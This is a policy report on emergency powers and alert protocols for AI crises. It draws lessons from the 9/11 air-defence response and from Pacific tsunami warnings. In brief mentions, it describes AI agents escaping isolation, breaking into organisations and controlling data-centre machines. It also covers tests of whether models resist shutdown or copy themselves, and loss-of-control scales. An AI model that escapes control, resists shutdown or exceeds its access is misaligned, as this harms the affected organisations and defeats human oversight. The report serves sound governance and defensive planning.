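On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners over the eastern United States. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth, United 93, crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, was responsible for telling the military about hijackings. The military response was the job of the north-eastern sector of NORAD, the command that had raised the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980.

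Jones (2011), in *The First 109 Minutes*, an official Air Force history, compares the times. All are a.m., New York time.

| Flight | FAA believes the flight is in trouble | FAA tells the sector | Crash | Warning before the crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 8 minutes 33 seconds |
| United 175 | 8:53–8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 | 11 seconds |
| American 77 | 8:56–9:00 | 9:34, as missing | 9:38 | 3 minutes 46 seconds |
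| United 93 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The standing protocol caused part of the delay. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, a controller had to tell a supervisor, who passed the report up through managers to FAA headquarters. Headquarters would then ask the Pentagon's command centre for help, the centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office, and the order for a fighter would go down through NORAD. The fighter was meant to follow discreetly, five miles behind the hijacked aircraft.

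Controllers in Boston skipped most of these steps and phoned the sector directly about American 11. The sector's commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold later recalled telling him to go ahead and saying "we'll get authorities later". Even so, the fighters took off after American 11 had crashed.

Controllers in Cleveland followed the protocol. At 9:36 they asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The centre replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the centre raised the question with FAA headquarters, where an official said that everyone had just left the room. Headquarters never asked the military for help with that flight.

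Only the president or the defence secretary could order the military to shoot down an airliner. The order then took this course:

- 10:03. United 93 crashes.
- 10:07. The sector first hears that United 93 is a hijacking.
- Shortly after 10:10. The sector tells the fighters over Washington that they have "negative clearance to shoot".
- Between 10:10 and 10:15. Vice President Dick Cheney, in a White House shelter, authorises fighters to engage an aircraft that an aide reports to be 80 miles away. It is probably United 93, whose projected path the FAA is still following.
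- 10:18 to 10:20. Cheney calls President George W. Bush, who confirms the order.
- 10:31. The order reaches the sector through an instant message.

Cheney decided almost immediately, but the order took another 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The sector's commander did not pass it on to the pilots because he was unsure of its ramifications. His officers did not know how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots had been told only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney nevertheless told Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had their orders.

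A second group of armed fighters was circling Washington under opposite rules. A National Guard wing at nearby Andrews Air Force Base had sent them up at the Secret Service's request. Those that took off from 10:42 flew "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew of these aircraft that morning, and Bush and Cheney did not know of them either.

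### Would earlier authority have helped?

The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*, written soon after the attacks, blamed the loss of the second and third aircraft on the White House's sole authority to order a shootdown. The Commission's timeline shows that permission to shoot would have changed nothing in either case. The New York fighters were waiting off Long Island when United 175 struck, and nobody had told their controllers about the flight in time. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the nearest alert fighters were about 150 miles away.

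Advance permission to fire might have mattered for United 93. The Commission estimated that the aircraft would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not intervened. The shootdown order reached the sector at 10:31, at least eight minutes too late. With advance permission, the sector would have had 6 to 16 minutes from the 10:07 call to find and stop the aircraft. If Cleveland's controllers had been free to phone the base at 9:36, the military would have had 37 to 47 minutes. Authority to give a warning would have saved more time than authority to fire, and a mistaken warning would have done far less harm than a mistaken shootdown.

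Under looser rules on shooting, fighter pilots could have killed people by mistake. That morning the military received false reports that American 11 was still flying towards Washington and that hijackers had taken a Delta airliner. At about 10:30 Cheney again authorised fighters to engage an aircraft five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

Officials took the easily reversible decisions much faster. At 9:25, the command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide while FAA executives were still discussing whether to do so. After the Pentagon was hit, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, which nobody had done before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and if the order had been a mistake, the passengers could have resumed their journeys.

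Within days of the attacks, Bush, Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved new rules. As the New York Times reported in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (2001), Arnold could now order the destruction of an airliner over the continental United States, and General Norton Schwartz could do so over Alaska. They could do this only as a last resort, when an attack was seconds away and there was no time to consult the president or NORAD's commander. Unlike Eisenhower, the Bush administration announced the delegation, though it did not say when it would apply. Britain kept the decision with the prime minister.

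The new rules came with other changes that probably mattered more. NORAD opened a direct telephone line to the FAA, which posted a liaison officer in its operations centre. The number of fighters ready to take off within ten minutes rose from 14 to more than 100. In the first two weeks they took off several times in response to false alarms.

### What an AI duty officer might be allowed to do

An AI company or a government could give similar permissions to whoever is on duty, at any hour. The table lists possible terms for four actions. The time limits are only illustrations.

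| Action | Trigger | Scope | Reversibility | Expiry | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend access to a model | The model is attacking outside systems | The accounts involved, then the whole model if that fails | High, though customers lose service | 6 hours | Company and regulator, the same day |
| Stop a training run | Agents get past their isolation or coordinate without permission | That run and other runs of the same model | High if the company has saved a recent version | 24 hours | Staff who do not work on that model |
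| Disconnect a data centre | Agents control machines there and narrower steps have failed | Outside connections, with the power left on | Partial, because other users may suffer lasting harm | 1 hour | A minister at once, then a court |
| Warn a foreign counterpart | Harm may have crossed a border, even if the cause is unknown | Known facts and technical traces, without blame | A correction can follow, but the message remains | An update within 6 hours | Afterwards only |

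When the six hours are up, a suspended model should not restart automatically, since the danger might return, as it did at OpenAI in July. Under Eisenhower's instructions, expiry returned the decision to the president. Similarly, an AI rule could end the officer's authority at that point but keep the model off until someone more senior decided what to do.

Disconnecting a data centre is the hardest action to delegate. One building may run an escaped agent alongside a hospital's records and a bank's payments, and the duty officer may not know who else depends on it. The officer would need a list of these users, and the users would need somewhere else to run their systems.

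The person on duty also has to understand the authority and be willing to use it. At OpenAI on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 11 September, the sector's officers did not pass on an order because they did not understand it. A permission may save no time if someone reads it for the first time during an emergency.

### Powers that exist and powers that lawmakers propose

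At OpenAI, on-call teams may now end an experiment themselves. The European Commission has been able to order recalls of general-purpose models since August 2026, but a recall is a regulatory measure that a duty officer cannot order in the middle of the night. Most other emergency powers over AI are still proposals.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require developers of advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism but would leave companies in control of it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked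 an attempt to fast-track a bill of that name on 16 September, and that a House bill with the same name followed eight days later. The difference between the two approaches matters most when a company cannot see the danger or does not want to act, because under Kennedy's version nobody else could order a shutdown.

*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026. The developer would have to contain a problem first. The state could order a shutdown only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not act. Companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers. Independent experts would test these procedures regularly, including checking whether a model could resist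 shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. The deadline for reporting dangerous incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to halt a runaway AI system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

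The proposals are weakest on triggers. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that none of the three Californian and federal proposals it examined was law and that their triggers were still undefined. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) adds that it is unclear who would give the order and what it would shut off. Eisenhower spent more than two years on such questions, and his instructions still included a plan to attack a country that might have done nothing.

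### Abuse, error and misreading by rivals

An official with a shutdown power could misuse it, for instance to silence a model that criticises the government in the week before an election. California's plan adds to this worry because an order would stay in force while the company appealed. That rule would prevent a company from running a dangerous model throughout a court case, but it would also keep a wrongful order in force for just as long. A better rule would give the official 24 hours and then require a judge's approval for any extension. Some abuse would still be possible, since even a one-day shutdown can matter a great deal just before an election, so the law should also require the official to publish the order and the reasons for it.

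Mistakes are more likely than abuse. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could disrupt businesses overnight. A narrow scope limits that damage but does not help when the model itself is at fault. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, points out that AI also runs on laptops and phones. An official could therefore cut off hospitals that use a model through its developer while an attacker's private copy kept running.

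A rival government might also wrongly conclude that a sudden disconnection was preparation for a cyberattack, and act first. A message saying that the disconnection was a safety measure would help, but a government planning an attack could send the same message.

Telling rivals in advance would make the explanation more credible. A government could publish the steps its officers may take and how long each may last, without revealing the exact thresholds. It could also announce its shutdown tests beforehand, so that foreign governments could compare a sudden disconnection with a planned one.

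## Tsunami warning centres and automated alerts across borders

The duty staff of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii can warn the 46 member countries of the Pacific system about a dangerous wave without asking anyone's permission, but they cannot order an evacuation. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, which coordinates the system, leaves that decision to each government. A tsunami may reach one coast in minutes and another the next day, so the same emergency can have both short and long harm windows. An AI emergency could too.

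### From earthquake to evacuation

Kong and Wang (2025), in *PTWC Enhanced Products*, a set of training slides for national officials, give target times for most steps.

| Step | What happens | Time after the earthquake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Shaking reaches the nearest of more than 700 seismic stations and sets off an alarm in Hawaii | 1 to 3 minutes |
| First estimate | Analysts work out the location, depth and magnitude | 2 to 6 minutes |
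| First message | The centre sends national contacts an information statement or a threat message | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Wave forecast | A computer model estimates wave heights along each coast | 10 minutes to 1 hour |
| Sea-level readings | Coastal gauges and deep-ocean buoys show whether there is a tsunami and how large it is | Depends on the distance to the nearest instrument |
| National decision | Each government chooses an alert level and warns its public | Each country sets its own target |
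| Evacuation | Local authorities clear the coast | Allow 3 hours once it starts |

Warning centres base the first message on the earthquake alone, before anyone knows whether there is a tsunami. In the slides' sample criteria for the South China Sea, a shallow undersea earthquake of magnitude 7.6 or more is enough for countries to evacuate coasts within 1,000 km that a wave could reach in under three hours.

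The centre can still predict when a wave would arrive, because a tsunami's speed depends on the depth of the water:

speed = √(g × depth),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. In an ocean 4,000 metres deep, that gives about 198 metres per second, or 710 km an hour. Height is much harder to predict, because it depends on how the seabed moved, which nobody can see. Deep-ocean buoys help here. Each one relays data from a pressure sensor on the seabed, which can detect a wave only a few centimetres high as it passes overhead.

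Until 2014, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center placed countries under a "watch" or a "warning". According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014), this caused confusion when a government had chosen a different level. The centre now forecasts wave heights and leaves the alert level to governments. Kong and Wang suggest clearing beaches and harbours for waves of at least 0.3 metres and evacuating the coast for waves of at least one metre. If the waves are three to six hours away, a government need only prepare to evacuate. The three-hour limit is based on the time Hawaii needs to clear all its coasts, so a country that needs five hours should start earlier.

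Each country also designates a contact that can receive messages at any hour. The guide defines this contact as an office or position, not a named person, who might be asleep or have changed jobs. Kong and Wang advise national centres to prepare message templates that a computer can fill in, but to have a person review each message before it goes out.

Official warnings are not fast enough for the coast nearest the earthquake. Where waves could arrive within 30 to 45 minutes, Kong and Wang want people to treat the shaking as the warning and leave without waiting for an official one.

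### The Indian Ocean, 26 December 2004

The earthquake off Sumatra on 26 December 2004 had a magnitude of at least 9.0, and its tsunami killed almost 230,000 people. NOAA (2004), the American agency that runs the Pacific centre, published a timeline of what its staff knew and did. The table shows the timeline in time elapsed since the earthquake, with "about" marking times that NOAA was still checking.

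| Time after the earthquake | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 minutes | The alarm sounds in Hawaii |
| 15 minutes | The centre tells Pacific countries that their coasts are not at risk |
| About 16 minutes | Waves reach northern Sumatra |
| 1 hour 5 minutes | A second message mentions a possible tsunami near the epicentre |
| About 1 hour 46 minutes | Waves reach Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
| About 3 hours 31 minutes | Waves reach the Maldives |
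| 4 hours 13 minutes | Reuters reports deaths in Sri Lanka |
| 4 hours 26 minutes | The centre gets its first sea-level reading from the Indian Ocean |
| 7 hours 16 minutes | The US State Department holds a conference call with its embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius |

The centre detected the earthquake in eight minutes but learned of the tsunami from a news story more than four hours later. Its staff had first estimated the magnitude at about 8.0, which made an ocean-wide tsunami seem less likely.

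Even the second message, sent about 40 minutes before the waves reached Sri Lanka, did not go there. The Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* reports that Indonesia and Australia received it as members of the Pacific system, to which India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong. Douglas Johnson, an official at the National Weather Service, said of such countries that "we don't have contacts in our address book". A call might have reached Colombo in time if he had had the numbers, but Sri Lanka would still have needed a way to warn people on its beaches.

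The Indian Ocean had sea-level instruments when the December 2004 tsunami struck. Merrifield (2005), in *Tide gauge observations of the Indian Ocean tsunami, December 26, 2004*, collected recordings of the waves from gauges on islands and continental coasts around the ocean, so Reuters' *How the Indian Ocean gets tsunami warnings* goes too far in stating that there were none before 2004. However, only one gauge, on the Cocos Islands, was sending data that the Pacific centre could use, so a shared data feed might have helped as much as new equipment.

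The State Department set up the embassy call about 15 minutes after its operations centre had phoned the tsunami centre in Hawaii. By then the waves had already crossed Mauritius and were close to Madagascar. Diplomats could pass on a warning quickly once they knew about the danger, but nobody had arranged beforehand for the tsunami centre to tell them.

### The system built afterwards

Countries had discussed a tsunami warning programme outside the Pacific since 1985 with little result, according to NOAA. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, a basic regional system (the IOTWMS) was running by July 2006. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission reports that it relied mainly on an interim service from Hawaii and Tokyo, which sent advisories to national centres staffed day and night. Australia, India and Indonesia now provide alerts for the region. The IOTWMS's rulebook, the *TSP Service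 Definition Document* (2022), specifies the format of messages and what to do if two earthquakes happen at once.

Regular drills test whether the contacts still work. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission expects the Caribbean system's regional centre to run scheduled and unscheduled tests of its links with national contacts, then report the times. Unscheduled tests are a better check of whether anyone is on duty at night or on a weekend. Larger exercises use dummy messages about an invented earthquake. The Pacific countries held one in 2011 to try out the new wave forecasts and another in 2013 to check them. They gave up the old watches and warnings only after the second exercise.

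A revised global definition of tsunami warning services includes a procedure for withdrawing a false or incorrect message. Hawaii's emergency agency had no correction prepared when it sent a false missile alert in 2018.

### A low forecast in Japan and an early all-clear in Chile

On 11 March 2011, Japan's weather agency issued a tsunami warning three minutes after a great earthquake off the country's north-east coast. It had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, but the true figure was about 9.0, which meant the earthquake had released about 45 times as much energy as estimated. The agency forecast waves of six metres in Miyagi prefecture and three metres in Iwate and Fukushima. After 28 minutes, readings from offshore buoys led it to raise the forecasts to more than ten metres in Miyagi and six metres in the other two prefectures, and it later raised them again. By then large waves were reaching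 parts of the coast, and power cuts kept many people from hearing the new figures. More than 18,000 people died or disappeared.

The agency was right to send a warning after three minutes, because anyone who waited for the buoys would have had almost no time to leave. Its mistake was to include a wave height it could not yet know. Someone behind a five-metre sea wall who heard "three metres" could reasonably have stayed put. Now, if the agency cannot quickly establish the size of a very large earthquake, its first warning describes the expected wave as "huge" and gives no height.

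After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile in the early hours of 27 February 2010, the navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami alert, then mistakenly cancelled it about an hour later while more waves were still coming. In some towns the later waves were larger than the first. The tsunami killed more than 150 people, some of whom had gone back to the shore. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had warned Chile within about 12 minutes of the earthquake, but it had no power to keep the national alert in force. Leaving the decision to each country respects its sovereignty and makes use of its usually better local knowledge, but it also means that a correct international warning can fail because of one mistake in a national office.

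The navy, like OpenAI when it restarted its tests in July 2026, took a quiet period for the end of the danger.

### The Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025

On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula sent a tsunami across the whole Pacific. The centre missed its response-time targets, according to *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, slides by its director, McCreery. The first message went out after nearly ten minutes. It estimated the magnitude at 8.0 and warned of a threat to Russia and Japan. The second, after about 52 minutes, raised the magnitude to 8.7, and a forecast for the whole Pacific followed after an hour and 43 minutes. The first estimate was again far too low, since a magnitude 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as an 8.0. This time, though, the first message gave no wave heights that could mislead anyone.

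The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) opened with a notice that it was "for information only" and that national authorities would set the alert level. Their responses varied widely. South Korea's weather agency calculated that the waves would not affect the country's coast and told the public only about the earthquake. The Philippines evacuated more than 2,200 people. According to McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, Hawaii went from a watch about ten minutes after the earthquake to a warning at an hour and 18 minutes. The waves took about six hours to reach Hawaii, which left more than four hours after the warning to evacuate.

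Russia, the country closest to the earthquake, did not need the centre's warning. Kamchatka's tsunami service issued one at 23:30 UTC, five minutes after the earthquake and four minutes before the message from Hawaii. Waves ran up to heights of 19 metres on the northern Kuril Islands, but Russia reported no deaths.

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025) is a survey that 30 of the 46 member countries answered. Messages from the Pacific centre in Hawaii took about four minutes on average to arrive, mostly by email. Three countries reported much longer delays. Indonesia received the first message after 27 minutes, but it had already issued its own bulletin a minute before the centre did. Of 29 countries, 15 had acted before hearing from the centre.

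The survey is less reliable on how quickly countries then responded. It lists Fiji as taking 754 minutes to act, yet Fiji's own log shows a first notice 34 minutes after the earthquake and a tsunami watch less than two hours later. Countries probably interpreted the question differently. Those that did not answer may also have done worse than those that did.

### False alarms and the cost of evacuation

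A false tsunami alarm usually follows a real earthquake that produces small waves or none, and most alarms used to be false in this way. The 2014 guide described the centre's old procedures as "extremely conservative" and acknowledged that most places under a warning saw no destructive tsunami. American officials have long estimated that about three in four warnings for Hawaii since the late 1940s were unnecessary. Evacuating the islands for one of them, in May 1986, cost tens of millions of dollars in lost business and wages.

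Wave forecasts have reduced this problem but not ended it. After the Kamchatka earthquake, the Solomon Islands called the Pacific centre's forecast of waves of one to three metres a false alarm. A Japanese centre had forecast 0.3 to 1 metre there, and the waves measured 0.3 to 0.5 metres. Australia, which had correctly told its public that there was no threat, complained that the Pacific centre's published advice contradicted its own.

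The number of people who moved is hard to know. WMO's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific* (2025), from the UN's weather agency, refers to the evacuation of millions. The commission's survey counts 24,891 evacuees in Japan and gives no totals for several other countries, including Chile. The larger figure may include everyone governments told to leave, whether or not they went.

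The system tolerates many false alarms because a missed tsunami can kill thousands of people, while an unnecessary evacuation wastes money and a day's work. Forecasts of wave height also let governments respond more cheaply, since one that expects half a metre can close the beaches for an afternoon and leave the hotels open.

### What an AI alert system could copy

The centre sends its first message before it knows whether there is a tsunami, and this is the most useful feature to copy. A government that sees AI agents breaking into several companies could likewise warn others before anyone knows whose agents they are. Japan's experience suggests leaving out estimates of total damage at that stage. The message could give the time of the first known intrusion, the kind of system affected, the technical traces and the time of the next update. It should also show when its assessment was made,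 as Costa Rica requested for the centre's forecasts after the Kamchatka earthquake, so that readers can tell new information from old.

Governments would need contacts that answer at any hour. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat unread in an inbox, a weakness that an unscheduled test message would have exposed.

Agreed thresholds could link each alert to an action, as wave heights do in tsunami warnings. For example, one confirmed break-in by an uncontrolled AI agent might lead only to a message between contacts. Break-ins at three organisations in two countries within a day might lead governments to tell companies to cancel exposed passwords. Each government would still decide for itself whether to disconnect anything, which might make the arrangement acceptable to rivals. Separate decisions would also produce contradictory advice, as in Australia.

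Alert thresholds should be based on an emergency's effects, because its cause may be new. Tide gauges and buoys detect a tsunami whatever caused it, but the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had built its procedures around earthquakes, which account for nearly 90% of past tsunamis. After a volcanic eruption in Tonga sent waves across the Pacific in January 2022, the centre had to write interim procedures, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *PTWC Interim Procedures and PTWS products for Tsunamis*.

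How much harm such a system could prevent depends on how soon the first victim notices the attack. Suppose again that an agent breaks into a new organisation every eight hours, nine in all. An alert that goes out ten minutes after detection and arrives four minutes later, as it did for Kamchatka, might lead companies to start work within another half hour. If repairs take six hours, they are finished six hours and 44 minutes after detection. If the first victim notices the agent at once, the other eight organisations escape. If it takes two days, as Hugging Face probably did, the agent has already broken into seven organisations by the time the repairs are finished, and only two escape. Like the coast nearest an earthquake, the first victim has to protect itself.

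### Where the comparison fails

No one can hide an earthquake from other countries. Malaysia's software and a Russian seismic station both registered the Kamchatka earthquake within five minutes, and any country with a seismometer could check what Hawaii reported. By contrast, an AI company may be the only one able to see what its agents are doing, and it may have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about 29 days before it told Australia.

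Nuclear accidents are an intermediate case. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation, and governments agreed the convention on early notification later that year. A state has less to gain from silence if it expects others to detect the accident. Outsiders could also watch the Slammer worm spread, but a careful AI agent that uses stolen passwords leaves far fewer traces for them to find. Governments would therefore need reports from the companies that run the models and the data centres.

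An AI warning system could copy a tsunami network's sensors more easily than its forecasts. A tsunami warning centre can calculate when a wave will reach Hawaii because water depth determines the wave's speed. No such formula exists for an AI agent, which might attack targets in Chile and Japan in the same second and spare a company next door to one of them. An AI alert could therefore list signs for a government to look for, but could seldom include an arrival time.

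Tsunami forecasters also regularly learn how good their warnings were, because a locally damaging tsunami hits the Pacific every year or two on average, according to an exercise manual from the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. Cross-border AI emergencies, however, have been too few and too varied for anyone to calculate a false-alarm rate or set an alert threshold from experience.

Public alerts carry a risk in AI emergencies that they don't carry for tsunamis, because an attacker who sees one may change methods. If the alert describes a software flaw, other criminals can exploit it too. The Pacific tsunami warning system offers a partial solution. It publishes a short text for everyone and sends detailed forecasts only to national contacts. In an AI emergency, this arrangement would have to protect secrets as well as prevent confusion, and one careless or hostile recipient among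 46 could leak them.

### Automated AI alerts in 2026

Unlike tsunami alerts, the reports that companies make under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do not go straight to other countries. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would connect only those two governments.

Some parts of a cross-border alert system for AI emergencies already exist. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. The format would help countries compare incidents, but it does not provide a way to send alerts. Cybersecurity teams already have a standard, STIX, for describing signs of an attack in a form that software can read, so a computer could receive an alert and search a company's network for those signs within seconds.

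A fully automatic exchange would spread mistakes as quickly as accurate warnings. If one country's monitor mistook a company's legitimate security test for an attack, 45 other countries might block that company before anyone checked. Governments could let software send the technical traces immediately but require a person to approve any claim that an emergency is under way, much as a tsunami analyst reviews the computer's estimate. This approval would add only a few minutes, compared with the days or weeks that companies took in 2026 to discover what their agents had done.

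## Protocols and exercises prepared for AI emergencies

An alert that arrives within minutes saves little time if the recipient then has to find out who is in charge, which a standing protocol settles beforehand. Most protocols for AI emergencies are still proposals, and officials who have rehearsed such an emergency have mostly done so without one.

### What a protocol has to settle

Someone must have the power to declare an emergency at any hour. A protocol should attach that power to a post, such as the duty officer at an AI company or a national cyber agency. More than one post should have it, so that one hesitant official cannot hold up everyone else.

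The protocol also has to specify how much evidence officials need before they act. Attribution took seven days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and a rule requiring proof of AI involvement would have delayed the protocol's response until then. Some useful steps require only suspicion. If a hospital network is failing in a way that suggests an AI agent, officials can send the technical traces to the six largest model providers and ask each to search its logs. Five may lose an hour's work and find nothing, but a provider that finds the agent can stop it before anyone has proved who was running it.

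Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built this idea into a set of eight criteria. Assessors record how confident they are that AI played a causal role, instead of waiting until they are certain. Three kinds of event lead to immediate international escalation before anyone confirms harm: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as treating stolen weights as a critical incident only once the theft has led to death, injury or property damage. That would be too late in a fast emergency.

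Another criterion groups small incidents that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues cite the Grok chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, none severe enough on its own to trigger escalation. Similarly, if twelve hospitals had computer trouble on the same day and each reported only its own, the connection could go unnoticed.

They tested the criteria on ten incidents, most of them real. Under the criteria, five warranted escalation, two a lesser alert and three no international response. The only loss-of-control case warranted just an alert. They chose the incidents themselves and didn't time their work, so the test shows which cases the criteria would catch on paper, but little about how fast a tired duty officer would apply them.

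Each person on the contact list needs a stand-in, and callers should try the next name after a set time, perhaps ten minutes. On 11 September 2001, a question about fighter jets for United 93 stalled at a headquarters where everyone had just left the room. The list should also give a second way to reach each person, in case the emergency has disabled email or phones.

The first message can be a form with blanks for the details suggested earlier for a tsunami-style AI alert, the sender's confidence that AI is involved, and any steps already taken. The recipient must be able to check that the message is genuine. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, described one method in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit. Taiwan's government sends official text messages from the number 111, and each shows the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number. Governments could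 agree on a similar method for messages to each other's duty officers.

The protocol should list the actions that duty staff may take without further approval and when each permission expires, as with the delegated powers described earlier.

A protocol also has to define when the emergency ends. OpenAI restarted its tests too early in July 2026. Gomez and colleagues judge whether harm is reversible in four stages: containing the system, restoring control, repairing technical systems and repairing the effects on society. A protocol could follow the same order. The provider might keep the agent off until the agent is contained and the provider knows how it escaped, while the government might keep the emergency open until the hospitals' computers work again. Compensation claims could continue for years after that.

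### What the existing texts fix and leave open

The most detailed plan in the table below is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025). It covers cyberattacks in general and defines a large-scale incident only by its effects, so an attack by an AI agent with those effects would qualify even if no one had proved who or what carried it out.

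| Text | Trigger | Timing | First actions | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND's loss-of-control report (2025) | A shared definition and detection criteria, still to be agreed | Containment should be rapid | Developers escalate and contain; governments consider mandatory reporting | The threshold for an emergency |
| EU cyber blueprint (2025) | Disruption beyond one member state's capacity, or a significant impact on at least two | Outside experts within 24 hours of a request | Share technical information, assess the impact, brief ministers | A test for ending the crisis |
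| Chatham House paper (2026) | Conditions that activate emergency powers automatically | Drafts ready before the crisis | Demand data, restrict operations temporarily, open back-channels | What the conditions are |

The blueprint works at three levels. National incident-response teams exchange technical information, a network of crisis managers called EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences, and ministers in the Council decide on any political response. The two expert networks each decide for themselves when to activate, so neither has to wait for the other. EU-CyCLONe keeps an up-to-date contact list with the help of the EU's cybersecurity agency.

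The plan is weaker on the first few hours. It is a recommendation that only encourages governments to share news of a significant incident. An attack that badly damages hospitals in one country does not meet the definition of a large-scale incident if that country can handle it. The outside experts come from a reserve that should deploy within 24 hours of a request, but a one-day emergency would be over by then. Several of the tools that would save the most time had late deadlines. Diagrams showing who tells whom were due in June 2026 and a common scale of severity in June 2027, and the EU institutions have until the end of 2027 to agree on how to communicate securely.

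In the RAND report, Somani and colleagues deal with loss of control directly but leave others to write most of the procedure. They want developers to set escalation rules and rehearse them regularly. They also recommend protected channels for employees to report concerns. Such a channel might have helped in June 2026 if anyone at OpenAI had disagreed with the advice to let the test run.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue for keeping draft treaties ready. They cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A US-led draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states agree on a draft's main duties and wording in advance but build it from modules, so negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis.

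A draft prepared in advance could save months of negotiation afterwards, but it would not stop an AI agent on the first day. The Chatham House paper's more useful proposals for that first day are domestic emergency powers and crisis procedures inside existing organisations, since neither needs a new treaty. For example, it suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. It also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes. The paper says open multilateral talks will probably be too slow during the emergency itself.

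Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale from 0, where nobody has observed any sign of loss of control, to 5, where controls have fundamentally failed. At level 2 there are isolated incidents in working systems, and at level 4 they are widespread, with measurable harm and signs of deliberate concealment. A government could use the scale before an emergency to decide how many people to keep on duty. The scale is less useful in a sudden attack, because the lower levels depend on patterns that emerge over many incidents.

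It is unclear whether any country had a dedicated AI emergency plan in force by December 2026. The think tank CNAS (2025) called the US government's AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about authorities. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers how China's emergency system could cover AI. It defines a catastrophe as an event expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. That threshold may be sensible for sending national aid, but it would be too high for triggering first actions, since an AI agent that had disabled one hospital might not yet have killed anyone.

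### What exercises have found

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation in Washington, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American agencies and foreign governments. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then faced signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in most intellectual work). One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such case.

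The institute did not report how many people took part or how long decisions took. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later cited two of its exercises as evidence that policymakers understand loss of control less well than AI companies do. Their claim is plausible, but the exercises were meant to test an assumption the institute's working group already held.

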